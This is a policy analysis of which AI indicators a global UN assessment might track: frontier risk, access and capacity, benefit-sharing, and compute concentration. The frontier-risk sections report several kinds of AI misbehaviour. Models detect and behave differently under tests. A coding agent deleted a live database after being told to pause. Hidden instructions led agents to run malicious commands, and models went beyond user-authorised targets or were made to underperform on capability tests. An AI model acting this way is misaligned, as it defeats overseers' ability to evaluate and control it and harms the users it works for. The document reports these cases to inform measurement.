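METR keeps having to add longer tasks so that the best models don't run out of them. In January it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 (METR, 2026), and in November it added much longer ones. It also added work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, another research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A minister should therefore not assume that a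 model that can do "a working week" of these tasks can do a week of any official's work.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature.

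These objections matter less for a warning than for a precise description. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the newest results, a task length measured at 40 hours could really be as short as 17 or as long as 92. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, however, such an error changes the date at which models reach a given length by only a little over four months. A global assessment could reasonably report the trend and treat the lengths as approximate.

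Unlike task length, tests of dangerous capability distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The second finding is more worrying, but it is also harder to turn into an indicator because each developer ran its own tests against its own threshold. The UN Panel found no standard evaluation or outside verification behind such thresholds.

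Governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five large developers, including agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, but the UN Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The models have also become harder to test, because they increasingly detect when they are being tested and can behave differently as a result. A low score may mean that a model is safe or that it detected the test, and an assessment that reports falling scores as progress would need a way to distinguish the two.

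Published figures for safeguards vary widely. According to the UN Panel, attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target their user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The UN Panel and OpenAI figures measure different failures in different systems, so they can't be combined into one series. OpenAI's test also can't show further improvement now that the newest model scores 0%.

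Counting published frontier safety frameworks is easier than tracking frontier risk, but it doesn't measure how strong companies' safeguards are. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and that number is clear and has a clear source. However, a company can publish a good framework and still have weak safeguards.

Of the four measures, only incident reports record harm outside a test, but their number depends heavily on who is counting. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it has postponed its high-risk obligations by 16 months. As more countries start to collect reports,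 the global count will rise even if AI does no more harm than before.

Narrow categories are easier to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation, for instance, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The reports that are useful for early warning are often about small accidents. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes. The damage was limited to one company, but an agent that ignores an instruction to stop would be a much larger problem in a power grid.

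### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 two leading developers began to argue over another candidate indicator, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that has narrowed the next word fragment to two equally likely options has a perplexity of 2, and a better model has a lower one. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers.

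Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), judging that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the help to competitors. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026)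 reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and adds Anthropic's curve to OpenAI's. But Kaplan finds three faults with using loss as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below are from Kaplan's reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index means a more capable model.

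| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores far higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

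Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the measured loss by setting up training or formatting the test differently. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their values. The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

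Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers one estimate of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models with the same perplexity whose weights anyone can download, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading closed models, especially if a cap left developers with no other way to improve. A perplexity limit would then slow progress less than its supporters hope, though it would probably still have some effect.

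Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. But the capability index in the table is Anthropic's, so using it would replace one company's measure with another's unless outsiders did the measuring. Kaplan raises the idea of evaluators who work inside the companies, while The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays.

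OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and people began arguing publicly over how to game it within two weeks of the proposal to tie limits to it. Task length could be gamed too. If an export licence or a mandatory pause depended on METR's figure, a developer would have a reason to want a low one, and the UN Panel warns that people could instruct a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability test. The rule that bars the Panel from prescribing policy gives some protection, because companies have less to gain from distorting its figures as long as those figures have no automatic consequences.

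### Why states might resist

Neither the United States nor China appears to have taken a public position specifically on frontier-risk indicators, so their likely objections are inferred from their interests and from what they have said and done on related questions.

The most obvious objection is that a table of dangerous capabilities would mostly list American and Chinese products, since 94 of the 107 notable models that the UN Panel counted for 2025 came from those two countries. In Geneva the White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. A government that promotes its companies' AI abroad would probably not welcome an annual UN list of that AI's failures. But the companies already publish some of this information, as OpenAI did with its 48%, and foreign buyers have more reason to trust a good result from an independent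 source, an argument that will persuade companies that expect to do well.

The American government also wants to know about frontier risk, but through channels it controls. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of which software flaws a model can exploit would help attackers. An assessment could publish the level and trend of a risk and leave out the method. METR did something similar in November, when it released a study estimating that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, with heavy redactions that left readers little with which to check the figure.

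The available evidence suggests that China is more interested in shared testing than resistant to it. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. In September a Chinese national standards committee added a framework for the risks of AI agents to its safety guidance. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Bengio's warning of catastrophic harm without objection in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), although a news report is weak evidence of policy.

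Both powers may find it easier to accept indicators like those in the World Internet Conference report, though its contributors state that it does not represent any country's position. Its 22 indicators cover how well governments have prepared for frontier risks, in areas such as law, institutions and evaluation, and the report expressly avoids ranking the countries. Such a list would embarrass officials more than companies, and it would omit the capabilities that officials are supposed to prepare for.

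Countries that import AI worry instead that a finding of danger will become a reason to refuse them the technology. The UN Panel itself expects national security considerations to restrict access to the most powerful models. In July, Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings paper on the summer's summits, referred to a Trump administration "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models.

In the Safety Report, Vaishnaw links safety to inclusion and calls "fair access to compute and data" essential too. This is consistent with the worry, though Vaishnaw does not state it.

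However, suppliers can already cite classified grounds for refusing to provide a model. A public measure would at least let the refused country check whether the model is more dangerous than others that anyone can download. But it would also give a better excuse to a supplier looking for one, so this only partly answers the objection.

The best-supported objection is that distant risks crowd out present harms. The World Internet Conference paper treats crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report to emerging risks, they dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all covered in the 2025 edition. They left such subjects to other assessments, including the UN Panel's. If the Panel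 also put frontier risk first, those subjects would lose space in both.

Two things weaken this objection. Frontier-risk measures can cover harm that is happening now, including scams and cyberattacks, and incident reports do so by definition. It is also hard to judge how distant a risk is when capabilities change this fast. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They relied on evidence from before December 2025, and at the doubling times reported since, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of roughly three to ten in a year. Their judgment may still hold, but somebody needs to keep checking it. An assessment that took both points seriously would start with incidents and safeguards and report the more speculative risks alongside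 them.

Supporters of risk measures also argue that the countries with the weakest defences would benefit most from them. The UN Panel found the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Britain and the United States have institutes that can test models, while a country without one depends on what others publish.

Whether a developing country gains anything from tracking frontier risk depends on the choice of measure. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local conditions. The Panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A Kenyan bank regulator would learn almost nothing about that scam from the length of software tasks a model can complete, but a good deal from how often safeguards fail in Swahili.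 The regulator would also need staff who could act on the figure, and fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy.

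## The case for tracking access, capacity and shared benefits first

People who want an assessment to begin with access and capacity argue that most countries can neither build nor inspect advanced AI models, so a report focused on those models serves the few governments that can do both.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes most UN members as dependent on "systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". It also cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

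Developing countries' inability to inspect AI systems gets less attention than their inability to build them. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, calls the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all. Developing countries need help evaluating models, setting standards for what the state buys, and collecting incident reports. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN Panel, also said in Geneva that countries in the global South lack the capacity for evaluation, security audits and standard-setting, and that AI agents have widened the gap (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, Xinhua).

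Unequal access may also be hard to correct later. The UN Panel says that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing trained people and the chance to influence technical standards. A country that gets cheap access in ten years will get it on terms that others have set. Some of these losses are reversible, since governments can rewrite standards and engineers do come home, but reversing them takes longer than buying subscriptions.

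Still, a report centred on risk can also help countries without laboratories, because a health ministry that cannot test a model itself can refuse to buy one that failed a test elsewhere.

### What governments have asked for

All governments accepted a general version of the case when they adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The United Nations lists the Dialogue's subjects on its website, and they include access to AI applications and capacity in high-performance computing for developing countries. In July 2024, the General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China drafted, also without a vote and with more than 140 sponsors. Neither resolution specifies an indicator to track.

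The Group of 77 and China negotiates as one bloc, but its members want different things from AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects most of the statements below, which were made at the General Assembly in September 2026. China's statement comes from its ambassador's speech in Geneva in July, reported by Xinhua in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). None of the statements proposes an indicator, so the last column is an inference.

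| Government | What its representative said | A measure that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | The price of AI services relative to local incomes |
| DR Congo | Backed a fund for capacity building, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt | Money paid into the fund |
| South Africa | Africa must help shape the rules and process more of its own minerals | The share of the minerals' value that stays in Africa |
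| India | Each nation has the right to develop its own models | Models built or adapted at home |
| China | Countries have the right to choose AI products without taking sides | The number of suppliers open to a country |
| Nigeria | Refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and pointed to uses in health, schools and farming | The use of AI in public services and on farms |
| Argentina | Promised no pre-emptive regulation, limited liability and tax incentives | Private investment in AI |

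These measures can move in opposite directions. Bangladesh could get cheap access by importing all its AI, which would not raise a count of home-built models. China's principle suits buyers, but China also sells AI, and each Chinese company that enters a market adds to the number of suppliers there. The two African governments that mentioned minerals were talking about the terms of trade as well as aid. Argentina asked for neither and distrusts government control over innovation, so governments in the global South do not all want capacity funding.

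Pakistan shares concerns with both sides of the argument over what to track first. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that the country takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan would presumably want figures on dangerous capabilities and on refused access in the same report.

Another question is whether to measure countries one by one. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day in Geneva, a panellist on Latin America says that for the region technological sovereignty "is not about doing everything alone". If several small states shared a computing centre, a count of chips within their borders would make each appear to have no computing capacity. An indicator of the computing power their researchers can use would show the centre's value.

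### The consultation before Geneva

The UN's written consultation before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, is the closest thing to a poll on priorities. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, human oversight, and AI's social and economic effects also ranked high.

The United Nations lists its own summary on the Dialogue's website as *Insights from Written Submissions*. Most accounts that repeat the ranking of themes omit the method behind it. IT-Online and Tanner et al. both give the order, but no percentages, number of governments, or explanation of how the UN arrived at it.

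The United Nations' consultation form listed the seven themes of resolution 79/325 and let each respondent select up to four. The ranking is therefore probably based on how many respondents chose each theme, in which case nobody had to choose between capacity and safety. For example, if 81 of 100 governments chose capacity building and 79 chose safety, and the numbers were reversed among 100 charities, the two groups would rank the two themes in opposite order despite having almost identical views.

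The form asked for themes that reflect the respondent's priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so a ministry that runs training programmes might choose capacity building because it does that work, even if it considers another problem more serious.

The respondents were also self-selected. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the most. Many of the groups outside government must therefore have been from the global South, which makes it hard to read the result as poor countries asking for capacity and rich countries asking for safety. Groups outside government don't necessarily oppose capacity building either. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an international alliance on human rights and technology, asked in a joint submission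 (CCG and GNI, 2026) for dedicated capacity-building money that would benefit civic groups as well as governments.

The consultation is decent evidence that governments care about capacity, which their speeches already show. It doesn't reliably show how strongly they prefer capacity to safety, and it records no preferences between indicators.

### From technology to economic outcome

The UN Panel divides the process by which AI makes a country richer into five stages. The first is technology, which determines what is possible, followed by access, which determines who could use it. Adoption is when people build AI into their work, and diffusion is when it spreads, usually unevenly, across firms, sectors and countries. The last stage is economic outcomes. The Panel doesn't assign an indicator to each stage, but it is easy to suggest some.

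| Link | Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Test scores of leading models in a country's main languages | Whether anyone there can get or afford the models |
| Access | The share of people online, or the price of a subscription relative to income | Whether people use AI, and whether the supplier can withdraw it |
| Adoption | The share of clinics, schools or firms that use AI in regular work | Whether the work improves |
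| Diffusion | The difference in use between large and small firms, or between city and countryside | Informal work, which surveys often leave out |
| Economic outcome | Productivity, wages and employment | How much of the change AI caused |

The early links are easier to measure but further from what governments want. A quarter of the world's population is offline, so lack of access remains a barrier, but the Panel is clear that access alone creates no economic value. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. A country that bought the same software but had no such network could report as many screenings while saving far fewer people's sight.

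Even a measure of results can mislead if it is taken too early. The Panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. On a later test, those who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed. Both tools would have looked successful on an indicator of adoption or of practice scores.

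For whole economies, early figures can instead understate the benefits. Firms that adopt a new technology have to spend time and money on training, data and reorganisation before output rises. Electricity reached factories decades before the gains in productivity became clear. A developing country that used AI well could therefore show no gain on an outcome measure for years, which is a good reason to report adoption alongside outcomes.

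Data on adoption are also weak, because much of the information about who uses AI, and for what, belongs to the companies that sell it. The Panel found no provider that publishes a usage total comparable across platforms, and no common standard for analysing usage without exposing users' private data. It recommends updating national statistical systems and giving them more access to developers' data. Until that happens, anyone assessing how far a country depends on foreign suppliers will have to ask those suppliers for the data.

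### Language coverage

Language is a promising subject for an indicator because it affects almost every step from access to shared benefits. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion.

The choice between those two numbers changes the result. A model that handled 200 languages well would cover less than 3% of all languages but as much as 20% of those that are ready. The same model might cover most of humanity if languages were weighted by their number of speakers. The government of a country with many small language communities would probably want both the share of speakers, to see how many people a model serves, and the share of languages, to see how many cultures it leaves out.

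It is difficult to measure how well AI systems handle a language. Machine translation systems can produce text in Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, but they have translated smallpox as syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A list of supported languages would still include Tigrinya. A more useful indicator would report scores on the same medical or legal test in each language, which means paying people who speak the language to write and check the test. Evaluators could test safeguards in the same languages.

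### A falling ratio and a growing gap

An assessment that measures AI use also needs a way to compare countries. In a hypothetical example, AI use doubles in rich countries and more than doubles in poor ones.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Use in rich countries | 20% | 40% |
| Use in poor countries | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio (rich divided by poor) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Gap (rich minus poor) | 15 points | 28 points |

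A government can accurately report that the ratio fell from 4.0 to 3.3 if it wants to show progress, or that the gap nearly doubled if it wants more funding.

If the rich countries had 1 billion people and the poor ones 6 billion, it would also be true that about two thirds of the new users lived in poor countries. Yet poor countries would end the period at 12%, still below where the rich ones started.

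The ratio measures relative speed. It falls whenever use grows by a larger percentage in poor countries than in rich ones, so it tends to look good when use in poor countries starts near zero. The gap shows how differently people live now, but it usually grows in the early years of any technology that rich countries adopt first, and it has to shrink once they approach 100%. A third option is to report the lag, which is the number of years since rich countries were at 12%. Assessors can avoid much of the dispute by always publishing the two levels and choosing the headline comparison before the data are available.

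### What readiness indexes count

To track capacity, an assessment could borrow from UNESCO's readiness assessment method, published in 2023. The method is a long questionnaire about one country at a time. It covers law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, and leads to a national report with recommendations. UNESCO did not design it to rank countries.

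UNCTAD's index ranks 170 countries by combining figures on internet connections, skills, research, industry and access to finance. However, it measures readiness for "frontier technologies", a group that includes solar power and gene editing as well as AI. It has no component for laws or for the ability to audit a system.

A country that passed an AI law and hired inspectors would therefore get a better report from UNESCO but the same score from UNCTAD. If its banks lent more to private companies, its UNCTAD score could rise even if no one there used AI.

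The UN Panel divides AI capacity into infrastructure, talent, and the ability to govern and provide public services, citing UNESCO's method and the 2026 OECD.AI index. This division is more useful to a minister than a single score, because a country short of engineers needs a different remedy from one short of electricity. But most UN members had no part in designing the OECD's index, a political drawback it shares with the OECD's framework for incidents.

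All three describe what a country has or lacks. They contain little about what other countries have provided.

### Need, aid and benefit

Measures of need, aid delivered and benefit received are easy to confuse, but they put responsibility on different parties. A measure of need, such as the share of clinics without a reliable connection, shows what is missing but not who should supply it. A measure of aid holds the provider accountable for what it gave. A measure of benefit holds both provider and recipient accountable for whether the aid worked, though in practice the recipient government may get most of the blame.

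Suppose a company gives a health ministry cloud computing credits worth $10 million at list price, and the ministry uses $1 million of them before the rest expire. The company can report $10 million in aid, even though patients may have gained nothing and the ministry's clinics still have no internet connection.

The UN's own figures mostly measure the aid it provides. Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO told delegates in Geneva that 66 UN entities were running 623 initiatives in AI capacity building, according to the UN transcript. Only 87 of them involved more than one entity. The initiatives named countries 2,468 times, across more than 190 countries and territories, but a mention doesn't show that anyone there learned anything. Gabriel said that training and reporting on outcomes remained comparatively limited. A higher total next year would show only that the UN was running more initiatives.

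The same choice will arise for the Global Fund on AI, which Secretary-General Guterres has proposed as a way to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The UN Panel says only that such financing "may help". In February 2026 Guterres gave a target of $3 billion. The Panel estimates that five large American technology companies were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026, so the fund would equal less than two days of their spending.

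In its submission to the Dialogue, the Global South Alliance of civil society groups asked governments to build on the proposed fund and support ways of tracking the money (GSA, 2026). Tracking could cover the amounts pledged, paid in, spent or turned into working services, and each total is likely to be smaller than the one before. Contributors will look best if pledges are counted, but recipients have good reason to insist on counting what is paid in, because pledged money can't be spent until it arrives.

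### The precedent of target 17.7

The SDGs include an earlier attempt to measure what rich countries provide. In target 17.7, governments promised to promote the transfer of environmentally sound technologies to developing countries on favourable terms, "as mutually agreed". Its indicator, 17.7.1, measures the total funding for this purpose in developing countries. The indicator started in tier III, which meant it had no established method.

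The UN Environment Programme, the indicator's custodian agency, later found a method that uses customs records. The data now published are mainly the value of trade in technologies such as solar panels and water filters. The choice is understandable, because almost every country records its imports, while hardly anyone collects comparable figures on technology that a supplier sold cheaply or gave away.

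But the promise was about favourable terms, which trade figures don't measure. A solar panel that a Kenyan company buys at full price adds to the total, but free training for the engineers who install it does not. If the total covers world trade, sales between rich countries add to it too. The total can therefore rise every year without any rich country keeping the promise. By contrast, developing countries took part in rewriting Indicator 17.3.1, on finance for development.

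An AI indicator could easily have the same problem. Figures on chip imports and spending on foreign cloud services would be far easier to collect than figures on discounts, shared research or training. If an assessment listed them under "technology transfer", a country's rising payments to foreign suppliers would look like help from those suppliers.

### Dependence, scrutiny and the duty to pay

Access measures can also reward dependence. If a government signs a contract with one foreign supplier to give every citizen a chatbot, the country goes to the top of the access ranking, even though the supplier can then raise the price or leave. The UN Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access while losing practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the system fits local needs.

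Supporters can reply that this is why they want capacity measures as well. The two ambassadors who chaired the Geneva meeting also called for "capacity, not access alone" in the summary quoted by the UN Innovation Network. An assessment could report whether essential services have a second supplier, or could switch to an open-weight model that nobody can revoke. This is a good answer as long as the capacity measure isn't a simple count of equipment, which would include idle chips in a data centre bought for prestige.

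Aneja and Gupta make a more basic criticism, that the UN assumes more access to AI is desirable in itself and limited access is a deficit. A simple measure of adoption would count a hospital as behind if it tried a translation tool, found its Tigrinya translations dangerous and went back to human interpreters. Surveys could partly solve this by asking people who don't use AI why they don't. Among teachers, the most common answer is a lack of knowledge and skills, which supports the case for capacity building. People who have examined a tool and rejected it should be counted separately.

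Governments may also like capacity measures because they leave out sensitive subjects. A minister can show donors a figure on the shortage of computing power without embarrassment, but not one on police surveillance or on people an automated system wrongly refused a benefit. Aneja and Gupta found domestic surveillance largely missing from the Dialogue. The consultation ranking is consistent with this suspicion, but it is equally consistent with the innocent explanation that governments run the schools and networks and know what they lack.

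The shortages exist whatever a government's motive for wanting them measured. The better reply is to define capacity so that it includes scrutiny. The UN Panel already counts the ability to govern AI as part of capacity, so an indicator could cover whether a regulator has the staff and legal power to investigate the state's own AI systems. If a government supports other capacity measures but opposes this one, that would suggest it wants to avoid scrutiny.

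Donors have the opposite worry, that a published shortfall will lead to demands for money. No donor government appears to have publicly opposed an AI benefit-sharing indicator, so this is an inference from their interests and from the cautious wording of target 17.7. One reply is that measuring a contribution doesn't create a duty to make it, and the UN Panel could not set a quota. Donors would also get credit for what they give, and the Panel expects wider access to computing power to open new markets for suppliers. These points may reassure a finance ministry for a while, but donors know that supporters of benefit-sharing measures hope the figures will create pressure to pay.

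An assessment could make the measure easier to accept by counting all providers, including companies, development banks and other developing countries. To avoid repeating target 17.7, it would have to list gifts, discounted sales and ordinary sales separately.

China would then appear as a provider, although it negotiates alongside recipient countries. Its ambassador in Geneva called it a "pioneer in AI capacity building". Tanner and colleagues report that in July its planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications covering more than 20 countries. China compiled that list itself and decided what counted as a success. Collecting figures from the recipients would test China's claims as much as American or European ones. The Group of 77 and China may find it harder to agree on those figures than on a measure of need.

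## The case for tracking the concentration of computing power

Access figures measure what a country can use today, but not who could take that access away. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC (2026) reported. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government wanted to harden its own security systems first, perhaps within weeks. A ministry in Nairobi or Paris that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost all access to the model by the next day.

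People who want an assessment to track the concentration of computing power argue that whoever owns the computers can withdraw access, so an assessment should measure who holds power over AI as well as who uses it. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes compute as "a switch that someone, somewhere, has their hand on". The paper applies a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in which whoever runs the hub of a network can watch its users and cut off any of them.

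The June shutdown only partly supports tracking the concentration of computing power. The US government acted through the developer, Anthropic, and customers lost access to the models regardless of where the data centres were. A country with many data centres would have been no better protected unless it also had models that Anthropic could not switch off.

### Firms and countries

Some people who make this argument worry mainly about companies. Aneja and Gupta complain that the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue acknowledged the concentration of AI development but seldom showed who was responsible for it. The Panel did describe the problem. In 2025, 91% of notable models came from the private sector, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The Panel warns that dominant firms can charge high prices and may capture their regulators. If income shifts from workers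 to a few firms, countries that rely on taxing wages could also lose revenue.

Others worry about the power that control of compute gives foreign governments. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls and sanctions as proof that outsiders can restrict a region's access to compute. Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford researcher, compares countries that control compute to oil producers, which have outsized influence on world affairs, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The UN Panel says wider access would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

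These concerns require different indicators. If a court split Google in two, the largest owner's share of the world's compute would fall while the American share stayed the same. If France paid a national champion to build an enormous cluster, the American share would fall, but a handful of companies would still own nearly all the compute.

Governments have made arguments close to the case for tracking concentration, but none appears to have proposed a concentration indicator to the UN, so their support for one can only be inferred. India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both present domestic data centres as a way to protect national interests or sovereignty, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* In Geneva, Secretary-General Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues.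 Goal 10 ignored the incomes of the richest, and supporters of a concentration indicator want to avoid a similar omission by measuring who has the most computing power as well as who has the least.

### The dataset behind the 75%

The UN Panel's compute shares match those that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) published in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus, with chips suited to training AI, that when it began operating had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for such systems, then added up the advertised maximum speed of the chips in each. They removed planned systems, possible duplicates and doubtful entries, and calculated each country's share from the remaining 470 systems.

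The systems that Pilz and colleagues identified represent only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and coverage is uneven. The researchers estimate that they captured 43% of Meta's compute, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. They found less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Companies often announce only their largest systems, and Chinese companies may want to avoid attention from American regulators, especially if they use smuggled chips.

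Pilz and colleagues consider the country shares broadly representative because they could check them against other data, but they warn that a single additional system could change the distribution noticeably. In their data, China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and they can't tell whether this rise and fall really happened.

The comparison also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. At 16-bit precision, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China. Pilz and colleagues also convert each system into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, using the least precise format its chips support. That gives 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly eight. The ratio is presumably higher because more of the American clusters have chips that support fast 8-bit arithmetic.

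The data end in March 2025, sixteen months before the UN Panel published its report. The performance of the leading systems doubles every nine months, so the largest machines had probably become more than three times as powerful by then. The shares may have changed less, but nobody can assume they stayed the same.

### Location, owner and chip supplier

A computer in one country may belong to a company from another and contain chips from a third. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore ask how much AI compute is in a country, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

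The survey covered nine leading public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the global market. It found 132 cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only country with such a region in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

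Hosting a cloud region does not make a country independent, because the region's owner may be foreign. Only the United States, China and a few European countries host regions with domestic owners, though the survey leaves out small local providers that might add others. Only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which uses the Oxford data.

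The survey does not measure the size of each region, so estimates of who owns how much computing power have to come from other sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies own just over 5%. The five largest American owners held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| What researchers count | United States | China | Everyone else |
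|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of large clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 | 84 of 132, including 27 in the EU |
| Computing power, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% |
| Computing power, by chip designer | About 95% or more | About 5% or less | Very little |

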